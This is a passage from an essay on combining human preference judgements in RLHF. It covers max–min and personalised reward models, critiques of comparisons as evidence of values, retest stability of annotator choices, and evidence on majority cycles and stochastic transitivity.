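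*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies this idea to training. It argues that a single reward can't adequately represent diverse preferences, and instead uses several reward models, each for a different set of preferences. The policy then maximises the lowest average reward among them:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{k}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

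*MPO* (2025) shows how the max–min objective relates to maximising a weighted sum of the rewards. Choosing the least favourable weights produces the max–min objective, which gives priority to whichever set of preferences the policy serves worst.

This approach protects minorities but doesn't account for the size of each group. Suppose one group values only the gentle café answer, another values only the blunt one, and both value their preferred answer equally. Without the KL penalty, the policy would give each answer half the time, whether the groups split 60–40 or 99–1. The result also depends on which groups the developer decides to recognise.

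Zhong and colleagues make these choices explicit. They record which party each comparison came from, learn a separate reward for each party, and then apply a stated welfare rule. In their example, averaging the rewards leaves all three responses tied. Maximizing either the product of the rewards or the minimum reward selects B, which gives each party half of what it wants. The method still produces one policy for everyone, and it requires the developer to know each annotator's party.

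### A score for each user

Personalisation avoids choosing one policy by giving each user their own score. Most users provide too few comparisons to train a separate reward model. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that instead learn a few shared reward components and estimate how much each user cares about them:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, r_k(x,y).$$

If one component measures candour and another measures tact, a few of a user's choices may show which they want in advice about a café. A small set of additional parameters can then adapt the shared language model to that user. In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot could mention the grant only to students who want to hear about it.

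### The majoritarian reply

Defenders of majority rule can object that nobody has a reliable way to compare utilities between people. In Gölz and colleagues' model, someone with a utility gap of 1 and a consistency of 5 makes the same choices as someone with a gap of 0.5 and a consistency of 10. A careful annotator therefore looks like one who cares a lot, unless the developer assumes that everyone is equally consistent, as Gölz and colleagues do. Methods that protect the worst-off group need a further assumption about how score levels compare between groups, because adding 100 to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged but could change which group counts as worst off.

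Harsanyi's theorem doesn't solve this problem, because weighting everyone's utility equally already requires a common unit of utility. Voting doesn't require one, but giving everyone an equal vote assumes that differences in stakes shouldn't count. The Pell Grant example makes this assumption hard to defend, because being able to afford college clearly matters more than avoiding an irrelevant paragraph. Majoritarians have a better case when the stakes are less obvious and the people comparing them might favour their own side.

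Counting how strongly people feel also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to a group with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A few people who find a subject intolerable could outweigh a large majority with a mild interest in it.

Plural methods still require collective decisions. A model needs default behaviour for users it knows nothing about, and its rules on dangerous requests affect people other than the user. Zhong and colleagues take the list of parties, the weight of each party and the range of acceptable preferences as given. Someone has to decide these things, and a majority vote is one obvious way to do it.

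Personalisation has a different drawback. Halpern and colleagues note that it could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and that some researchers want to limit it for this reason. The risk is small when users disagree about length or formatting, which caused many of the annotator disagreements described earlier. It is greater when they disagree about politics, because a user who keeps choosing answers that support their opinions would teach the model to agree with them, and other people's preferences would do little to correct this.

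## The case that comparisons do not reveal values

Majoritarians and their critics disagree about how to combine people's choices, but both treat a choice as evidence of what someone wants. A more basic objection is that people's choices may reveal little about what they value, in which case even a perfect count of those choices would be poor evidence of what the majority values.

### A choice without its reasons

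In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the standard approach "preferentist". They say it assumes that people roughly maximise a utility function and that rational agents ought to maximise expected utility. It also assumes that an AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences, and with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences.

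Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, whereas a preference only ranks two options. Suppose two annotators compare a gentle and a blunt response about a sister's plan to open a café. Both pick the gentle one, the first because the blunt wording is rude and the second because nobody has seen the business plan yet. If the next prompt includes a hopeless plan, the second annotator may switch to the blunt response while the first still objects to its tone. Because their earlier choices were identical, a reward model trained on them has no way to predict this disagreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that without people's reasons, a model is unlikely to extend their preferences to new cases in ways those people would endorse.

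They also argue that some values have no common scale. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure country without political freedom may be unable to say which is better, which isn't the same as finding them equally good. If the two café responses were tied for someone, fixing a typo in the gentle one would make it the better response. If the person still can't choose after the typo is fixed, the responses weren't tied, and no pair of scores can represent that person's judgement, even though a form that requires a choice will record a preference.

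Preferences also change, and other people influence them. Some change because people learn or reflect, others because people adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a developer needs a further standard for deciding which preferences should count.

Finally, annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, which is a narrower question than what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a judgement of "goodness-of-a-kind". Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether the model should write them. If most annotators overlook some form of discrimination, a majority vote on harmfulness won't account for it.

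On this view, comparisons are useful evidence about values, but training should aim for standards that suit the system's role and that the people affected have agreed on. For a chatbot, these are the standards of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what someone values and helps with a hard choice without pretending to know the best option.

The argument is mostly conceptual, and it does not rule out reward models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow tasks such as travel planning, where people readily trade one consideration against another. They also think RLHF already works partly as they recommend, because annotators apply standards such as helpfulness. Annotators then resemble a jury more than an electorate, and should be judged by how well they apply those standards.

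### Whether there was a preference to record

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, ask whether annotators have a preference at all before the form asks for one. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | What produces it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or reduce its weight |
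| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the task, or the form distorts the answer | Fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, which may still be unsettled | Use it for training |

The first two categories come from older research on surveys and decisions. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people who were asked the same question months apart gave almost random answers on some political issues. In later experiments, people sometimes chose A over B but still rated B higher, and they made different choices when the same outcome was described as a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate".

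Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency checks. A developer can repeat a question later, reword it, reverse the order of the responses, or compare an annotator's answers to different questions about the same value. None of these detects an annotator who consistently reads "helpful" as "comforting" when the developer meant "informative". Detecting that requires other methods, such as interviews.

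The paper also reports data, but from ratings on a 100-point scale. In two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, the researchers looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the person had rated exactly the same exchange more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the 25 can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are. Ratings can also change when choices wouldn't, since someone who rates more generously on one day than another may still prefer the same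 one of two responses.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing them reversed the majority's harm classification on 18.6% of prompts. If less consistent annotators are also more lenient, their inconsistency won't cancel out across the group. But part of this link may come from the rating scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out these annotators would produce a better reward model.

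They accept that some inconsistency is informative. An annotator who picks the same response in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for it, and Gölz and colleagues interpret inconsistency this way in their model of average utility. But they object that an annotator who has no preference, or who reacts to the wording, can also pick that response 75% of the time.

### Asking the same person twice

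*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest with current chatbots. Participants compared two model responses to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 comparisons, or 68%. They did so in 74% (34 of 46) of the comparisons where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) of those where they had first called it "slightly better". The form allowed "about the same", so some of the changed answers may be ties rather than reversals.

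Even if the 75 judgements were independent, the margin of error on the overall figure would be about plus or minus 11 percentage points, and the result for slight preferences would be consistent with chance. The sample is also too small to establish that strong preferences are steadier than slight ones. The researchers nevertheless used only the "much better" judgements to build and test their reward model.

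Larger retests exist for moral choices, though not for chatbot responses. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), people repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, while researchers varied the order of the information. The larger of the paper's two studies recruited 82 people for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs.

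In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues followed 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions. If those who stayed were more conscientious than those who left, the true rate of change may be higher.

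These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 68% from the chatbot retest, because they count departures from a person's usual answer. Suppose someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time and the other answer 20% of the time. Two of their answers will then match with probability

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68.$$

Ignoring ties, the chatbot result therefore corresponds to a departure rate of about 20%, at the top of the range for the kidney choices.

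Keswani and colleagues found that some participants' choices changed because they began to consider fewer features of the patients, while others' choices seemed to vary at random. A developer might want to follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

### What more annotators can fix

A defender of comparisons can reply that a reward model doesn't need each person to be steady. Suppose 60% of people usually prefer the gentle café response, 40% usually prefer the blunt one, and everyone gives their usual answer 80% of the time. The gentle response then gets

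$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$$

of the votes. Its Bradley–Terry lead shrinks from 0.41 to 0.24, but it still wins, and collecting more votes makes that result more certain.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot responses, supports this reply. It repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates were nearly the same, with reliabilities of 0.966 without an advertising label and 0.975 with one, where 1 is perfect. The collective result can therefore be very stable even when individuals waver.

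However, the reply depends on both sides wavering about equally often. If supporters of the gentle response depart from their usual answer 30% of the time and supporters of the blunt one only 5% of the time, the gentle response gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 44% of the votes and loses. Splitting the data in half wouldn't reveal the problem, because both halves would contain the same imbalance.

A bias that most annotators share has the same effect. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) tested this by letting people vote between chatbot answers, some newly generated and others replayed so that the whole text appeared at once. Replayed answers won 22% of 474 decisive votes against fresh ones. In comparisons between answers to the same prompt, replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by about 26 percentage points. Their position doesn't explain this, since the left-hand answer won about half the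 time when both were fresh or both were replayed.

Voters often explained their choice by calling the replayed answer incomplete, superficial or incorrect, although the display didn't change its wording. They may have enjoyed watching an answer appear, which would be a real preference about the experience. But they gave reasons about content, so a reward model trained on their votes would treat a reaction to the display as a judgement of the text. This is good evidence that a majority can favour a response without recognising why. It is weaker evidence about paid annotation, where both responses are usually complete before the annotator sees them.

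Whether people read or hear a response can also affect how much its length influences their preferences. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared people who read responses with people who heard the same content. The listeners were less sensitive to length, and their explanations focused more on the user and less on how deeply the response covered its subject. Averaging about nine raters gave good reliability for audio (0.81, where 1 is perfect) and nearly as good for text (0.74), so average ratings can be fairly stable in each format even though people look for different things.

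This doesn't prove that preferring longer answers is a mistake, because readers, unlike listeners, can skim. Zhang and colleagues found disputes over length, so not everyone shares the preference. Confident tone and agreement with the user's opinion raise a similar concern. If most annotators reward these qualities without noticing, adding annotators will make the result more precise but won't correct it, and optimisation can then exaggerate it.

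### Asking people about principles

If people's choices are an unreliable guide to their values, a developer could ask about the values directly. Constitutional AI has a language model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, then trains it on the revisions. *Collective Constitutional AI* draws these principles from the public. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see it as a step in the right direction because it makes explicit that the model should follow principles for good assistance. They also argue that people can discuss high-level requirements more easily than every detail of a model's training.

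OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) combined principles with comparisons. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where the best response may be a matter of opinion. They ranked four responses to each prompt, explained their rankings, scored a set of written criteria and added their own. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a reasoning model, which ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The participants didn't vote on the Spec itself.

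Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The 80% figure is therefore good evidence that people agreed with this model's interpretation, but weaker evidence that they agreed with the Spec itself.

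OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model suggested edits and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher proposed edits after reading the responses, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed.

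OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals and adopted some changes, deferred some and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. They also considered risks that a ranking of four responses can't capture, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether they approved of the final proposals.

### Principles also need counting and interpreting

Written principles preserve more of people's reasons than comparisons do, but someone still has to combine them, and majority votes on principles can produce a result that the majority rejects. Suppose a chatbot should give the blunt café answer only if two things are true: assistants should volunteer bad news when a lot is at stake, and a sister's savings count as a lot. Three people vote:

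| Person | Volunteer bad news when a lot is at stake | A sister's savings count as a lot | Give the blunt answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent, but a chatbot that follows the two majority-approved principles will give an answer that two of the three people reject. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. As in a majority cycle, consistent individuals produce an inconsistent collective view.

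Principles also leave room for interpretation. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Different readers could apply this rule differently and produce different rankings. In a system trained on principles, a model often does much of this interpreting, so changing the model can change what the principles require in practice.

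People's attitudes toward principles can also be absent or unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their criticism to constitutional AI because people can endorse a principle they have never thought about before. This may be even more likely with an abstract statement than with a pair of concrete responses. Asking people for reasons, or giving them time to deliberate, may produce more considered answers, but it costs more and the format of the discussion could introduce biases.

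Zhi-Xuan and colleagues anticipate that people may not agree on principles. Where one person's use of an AI system barely affects others, they say each person can have a system that follows their own goals. For shared systems, they suggest norms that people *would* agree to after fair negotiation. They expect this to be easier than getting everyone to accept one scale for ranking all outcomes. But someone has to work out what people would agree to, and people's reactions to concrete responses are one of the few ways to check whether that person got it right.

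## Do majority cycles occur in human judgements of AI responses?

The majority cycles in the café examples were invented. If real judgements rarely form cycles, there is one fewer reason for a single score to fail to represent the majority. Most of the evidence on how often cycles occur comes from elections, food rankings, games and AI judges, because most datasets of human judgements about AI responses are designed in a way that can't reveal a cycle.

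### Where a cycle can come from

One person's choices can form a cycle. In 1969 Amos Tversky offered people a series of gambles in which each slightly larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. Some participants chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, whose chances looked almost the same, but chose the better chance when comparing the two gambles at the ends of the series, where the difference in chances was obvious. An annotator could likewise pick the shorter of two AI responses whenever their accuracy looks similar, but pick the longest over the shortest because it is clearly more accurate. Tversky had selected his participants for showing this tendency, so his experiment shows that such cycles are possible but not that they are common. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues later argued that much of the evidence for cycles within individuals is statistically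 weak.

A cycle can also come from combining the judgements of people who are each consistent, like Ana, Ben and Carla. This is the kind that matters for majority rule, because it would remain even if every annotator were careful and consistent.

Chance alone can produce a cycle too. Suppose three annotators each judge a different pair among responses A, B and C by flipping a coin. Two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, one in each direction, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time even though nobody has a preference. A raw count of cycles therefore means little unless we know how many people judged each pair. If mistakes are equally common on both sides, the cycles they cause disappear as more people judge each pair, while cycles caused by real disagreement remain.

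### Weak and strong transitivity

Researchers test for cycles by asking whether preferences are transitive. Because people's choices vary, the definitions use probabilities. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers B to C, then a majority prefers A to C. *Strong stochastic transitivity* also restricts the size of the last majority, which must be at least as large as the larger of the other two:

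$$P(A \succ C) \;\ge\; \max\{P(A \succ B),\, P(B \succ C)\}.$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. The model therefore predicts a larger majority for A over C than for A over B or B over C.

The five people's colour preferences satisfy weak transitivity but not strong transitivity. Three of the five prefer blue to red, and all five prefer red to green. Strong transitivity would therefore require all five to prefer blue to green, but only three do. The majority preferences contain no cycle, but the Bradley–Terry fit still ranks red above blue.

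This failure can't happen under strong transitivity. If a majority prefers A to B, the strong condition implies that A does at least as well as B against every other response. A then has the higher Borda score, and the ideal Bradley–Terry fit ranks it higher. A faithful score therefore needs only the weak condition to exist, but the strong condition ensures that the usual fitting method finds it.

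### When a faithful score exists

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair of responses is exactly tied, it is possible to score the majority's preferred response higher in every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The size of the gap between scores doesn't matter.

As with Ana, Ben and Carla, no scores can match majority preferences that form a cycle, because the scores would have to keep rising all the way round it. Without cycles, majority preferences put the responses in a single order, and a developer can number them from the bottom up.

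Liu and colleagues also show that checking responses three at a time is enough, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same step shortens any cycle of more than three responses.

### Why more responses make a cycle more likely

The classical way to estimate the frequency of cycles is to assume that every voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Social choice theorists call this the impartial culture assumption. With three options and a very large number of voters, a cycle then appears with probability

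$$\frac14 - \frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac13 \approx 0.088.$$

The first term is the coin-flip figure, and the second is the effect of individual consistency. A consistent voter who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, so no voter can support all three steps of a cycle. This makes it less likely that the three majorities will form one.

Each extra response adds many new groups of three. Ten responses contain 120 such groups, so at 8.8% each there would be between ten and eleven cyclic groups on average. Liu and colleagues prove that with $n$ responses and at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

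$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. It therefore approaches certainty exponentially fast.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, which allows some responses to be more popular than others. Each response has a positive weight $\lambda$. A person picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. If the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, a cycle still becomes nearly certain as the number of responses grows. They conclude that RLHF will fail to represent human preferences effectively.

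### What the theorem assumes about people

The Luce model has a property that weakens this conclusion. The probability that a randomly drawn person ranks response $i$ above response $j$ is

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score. In an unlimited population that follows the Luce model, majority preferences therefore match a score exactly, and there are no cycles unless weights are tied. The cycles in the theorem come from taking a limited number of people from that population and asking them about more and more responses.

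Suppose the gentle café answer has weight 3, the blunt one weight 2 and a refusal to answer weight 1. In the whole population, the gentle answer beats the blunt one 60–40 and the refusal 75–25, and the blunt answer beats the refusal 67–33. A randomly drawn panel of three people will still have cyclic majorities one time in 30, though that probability falls towards zero as panels get larger. This is consistent with the Luce version of the theorem, whose constants depend on the number of annotators.

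Under impartial culture, larger panels don't make cycles less likely. Every pair of responses is exactly tied in the underlying population, so even with a million voters, the majority on each pair is due to chance. But assuming exact ties on every pair is extreme. When Liu and colleagues instead chose the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of the populations had a cycle.

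Liu and colleagues can fairly reply that a language model can write far more responses than there are people to judge them. Many of those responses will be almost equally popular, so small chance differences in who is asked can create cycles even in a large group. But these cycles mostly involve responses that the wider public likes almost equally, so it matters less which one the model gives.

The Luce model may also understate cycles, because it gives everyone the same weights and has no room for groups with shared tastes. A population divided into three groups that rank the answers as Ana, Ben and Carla do has a cycle however many people are asked. Dice show another way in which a cycle can arise, through responses that divide opinion to different degrees. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, describe four dice with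 these faces:

| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |

Four dice can be numbered so that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each two-thirds of the time. If each roll represents how much one person likes a response, B is acceptable to everyone, C delights a third of people, and A pleases most people but does not appeal to the rest. Each person still has a consistent ranking. The Bradley–Terry model rules this pattern out by assuming that the random part of a response's appeal has the same spread for every response. Whether real preferences contain such patterns is an empirical question that theorems about random rankings cannot settle.

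### A cycle doesn't always affect the winner

A cycle may not include the best response. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle with majorities of 51% to 54%, but a fourth beats each of them with majorities of 51% to 53%. No score can match every majority in this example, but one that ranks the fourth response first still identifies the best response, which matters most.

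The chance that no Condorcet winner exists rises more slowly than the chance of a cycle. Under the same random-ranking models, the probability of a Condorcet winner among $n$ responses falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three annotators and close to $1/n$ with a large odd number of them. With three annotators, reducing this probability to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many responses. For a developer who only wants the top response, the probability of a Condorcet winner matters more than whether there is a cycle somewhere in the list.

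### Elections, jokes and sushi

Makhijani and Ugander counted cyclic groups of three options in existing data on elections, jokes and a video game. The number of options determines how many groups of three are possible.

| Data | Options | Groups of three | Cyclic groups | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election A5 | 16 | 560 | 5 | 0.9% |
| Election A9 | 12 | 220 | 3 | 1.4% |
| Election A17 | 13 | 286 | 18 | 6.3% |
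| Election A48 | 10 | 120 | 0 | 0% |
| Election A81 | 11 | 165 | 3 | 1.8% |
| County Meath election | 10 | 120 | 0 | 0% |
| Dublin West election | 13 | 286 | 0 | 0% |
| Jester joke ratings | 100 | 161,700 | 90 | 0.06% |
| *Street Fighter* characters | 35 | 6,545 | 476 | 7.3% |

Across the seven elections, 29 of 1,757 groups (1.7%) were cyclic, about a fifth of the rate random rankings would give. More than half of the 29 came from A17, the election with the fewest comparisons per pair (about 270). The two Irish elections had thousands of comparisons per pair and no cycles. This pattern is consistent with many of the cycles coming from near-ties in small electorates, but seven elections are too few to establish that.

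Sushi rankings provide similar evidence. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) used a Japanese survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. Among 249 women of similar age and background, majority preferences were not cyclic for any of the 120 sets of three kinds. The researchers had chosen these women to avoid serious violations of transitivity, so this result is weak evidence by itself. But the paper also reports that majority preferences among all 5,000 respondents were fully transitive, whereas random rankings would have produced about ten cyclic sets.

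Strong transitivity held much less often, in 69% of the groups of three in the selected sample and 77% in the full one. So even without cycles, roughly a quarter of the groups had majorities of sizes that the Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce exactly. This suggests that preferences like those for the three colours, where the fit can go wrong without a cycle, may be a more common problem than cycles.

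Studies of voting have found mixed evidence of majority cycles. Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 survey of earlier studies counted 25 cases of Condorcet's paradox in 265 elections, or about 9%. That may be too high, since researchers have more reason to write about an election with a paradox than one without. In *Behavioral Social Choice* (2006), Regenwetter and co-authors found little evidence of cycles in ballots and opinion surveys, and argued that it is unrealistic to predict cycles from random rankings. Large electorates can still have cycles, and Liu and colleagues cite a real example from a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard.

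Voters' preferences may be unusually orderly because many voters compare candidates along one political dimension. If every voter has a favourite point on a line and likes options less the further they are from that point, majority preferences can't form a cycle. Some disputes about AI responses, such as how long an answer should be, could fit that pattern. The café answers differ in candour, tact and neutrality, so there is less reason to expect people to compare them along a single dimension.

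### Games and other contests

*Street Fighter* had the highest share of cycles in the table because a character can have moves that work well against one opponent and badly against another, as in rock, paper, scissors. But the data had only about 42 matches per pair, so some of the 476 cycles probably came from chance. Makhijani and Ugander fitted a model that allows cycles, and in the strongest cycle it predicted, each character beat the next at least 59% of the time, which is a modest advantage.

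*A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes cycles as widespread in data on elections, games and other contests. Makhijani and Ugander call large amounts of intransitivity rare. Both can be right, because many datasets may contain some cycles while few groups of items within each dataset form one.

Duan and colleagues also show why a model's accuracy is weak evidence about whether cycles exist. In an invented example with five players and eight pairings, a model that can't represent cycles picks the wrong favourite in two of the pairings. It predicts 64.6% of individual matches correctly, compared with 66.7% for a model that gets every favourite right. A reward model could therefore misrepresent a cycle and lose only a percentage point or two on a standard test. Huang and colleagues found that modelling cycles in AI preferences improved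 accuracy slightly. This may be because cycles are rare, or because they are fairly common but have little effect on average accuracy.

Majority cycles could arise in comparisons of AI responses, much as they do in games, if people judge each pair by the quality that differs most. Responses don't act on each other as opponents in a game do, but each pairing can draw attention to a different quality. For example, a gentle answer may stand out for its tact when compared with a blunt one, but for how much guidance it gives when compared with a list of considerations.

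### Cycles in AI judges

Researchers have measured cycles directly in AI judges, the language models that compare responses in place of people. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked three judges to compare long answers to questions, repeated each request three times and took the majority verdict. GPT-4o's verdicts broke transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. The researchers don't state how many groups of answers these percentages cover, so their precision is hard to judge.

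Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar range with older judges. They used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare answers from sets of three chatbots and recorded the share of prompts on which the verdicts were not transitive:

| Chatbots compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Large gaps in quality between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
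| One clearly best, the other two similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| One clearly worst, the other two similar | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

The stronger judge was least consistent when the chatbots were hardest to tell apart. The weaker judge's inconsistency rates hardly changed, and they were not far below the 25% that coin flips would give. Xu and colleagues think the weaker judge often couldn't detect differences in quality and relied on biases instead, such as favouring an answer because of its position on the page. Position bias explained only part of the inconsistency in both judges.

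None of this is evidence about human majorities. A single model that contradicts itself is more like Tversky's participants, or an annotator who guesses, than a population whose members want different things. Averaging out the model's errors might remove its cycles, whereas combining the views of Ana, Ben and Carla creates one. A model that always followed one consistent ranking would have no cycles, even if the public's preferences had many. The results do matter to developers who use AI judges to produce training data, because a score fitted to cyclic verdicts can't match them all.

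The study by Xu and colleagues also shows how pooling hides cycles. When they averaged the stronger judge's verdicts over all prompts, showing it each pair of answers in both orders, they found no cycles among 20 chatbots. Votes on a public chatbot-comparison site can likewise show whether people's overall preferences between chatbots form a cycle, but the ranking of chatbots can be consistent even when there are many cycles among the responses to individual prompts.

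### Why most human data can't show a cycle

A majority cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, a comparison of every pair, and enough people to establish what the majority prefers in each. Common ways of collecting data each leave out something essential:

| How the data were collected | Why they can't reveal a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Two responses per prompt, several annotators | Two responses can't form a cycle |
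| Several responses, ranked by one person | The ranking is consistent by construction and gives only one person's view |
| Several responses, one label per pair from different people | A cycle can appear, but it may be an accident of who judged which pair |
| Preferences inferred from a numerical score | The numbers already put the responses in order |

The multiple-annotator datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied have only two responses per prompt, so they can measure disagreement but can't reveal a cycle.

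A very large dataset may contain almost no evidence about cycles. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human preferences, but by far the largest source is comments on Reddit and Stack Exchange. In that source, one comment counts as preferred to another if it was written later and still received a higher score. If comment A outscored B and B outscored C, then A outscored C, so these preferences can't form a cycle, whatever the readers thought.

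OpenAI's collective alignment project comes closer to providing the data needed to test for majority cycles. Where enough participants ranked the same four responses, an analyst could work out the majority preference on all six pairs. With only a few people per prompt, the rankings could suggest a cycle but couldn't show that the wider public has one.

### A test that can confirm transitivity

Most statistical tests assume that preferences are transitive and reject that assumption only on strong evidence. A failure to reject it may mean that there are no cycles or that there are too few data to detect them. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) presents a test that starts from the opposite assumption, that transitivity fails somewhere. The test rejects this assumption only if the data make it implausible, so a rejection is evidence that there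 is no cycle.

The test measures how far the results are from the nearest pattern that would break transitivity. Suppose 100 people judge each pair of café answers, and the results match the percentages from the Luce example: gentle over blunt 60–40, blunt over refusal 67–33, and gentle over refusal 75–25. There are two ways to turn this into a cycle. One is to suppose that the public doesn't really prefer the gentle answer to the refusal, which would mean the 75–25 result was a fluke. The other is to suppose that the 60–40 and 67–33 results were both flukes. For each explanation, the test adds up

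$$2n\Big[\hat p\log(2\hat p) + (1-\hat p)\log\big(2(1-\hat p)\big)\Big]$$

over the results that it has to dismiss, where $n$ is the number of people per pair and $\hat p$ is the observed share. The totals are about 26.2 and 15.8. The test uses the smaller one, since that explanation is the more plausible, and compares it with a threshold of 4.23 for a 5% risk of error. Transitivity passes easily. With the same percentages but only 25 people per pair, the total would be about 4.0 and the test would be inconclusive.

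With more than three responses, the test repeats this for every group of three and takes the lowest result. Toyoda proves that the same threshold works for any number of responses, because every group has to pass. In simulations with a clear cycle, where each majority was 60–40, the test never wrongly classified the preferences as transitive in 2,000 attempts.

The test requires a lot of data. Toyoda simulated 100 to 900 independent comparisons of every pair, and leaves designs with missing or unequal comparisons to future work. Fifteen responses have 105 pairs, so 900 comparisons of each pair would take 94,500 judgements for a single prompt. Asking people to rank all the responses at once would take less work, but the resulting pairwise judgements wouldn't be independent and would need a different test.

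### A study that would settle the matter

A study could test for majority cycles directly by using 100 real prompts, including some on which people are likely to disagree about values, with four responses to each. If 300 randomly chosen members of the public judged each of the six possible pairs of responses, and nobody judged more than one pair for the same prompt, the study would need 180,000 judgements. Developers already use much larger collections.

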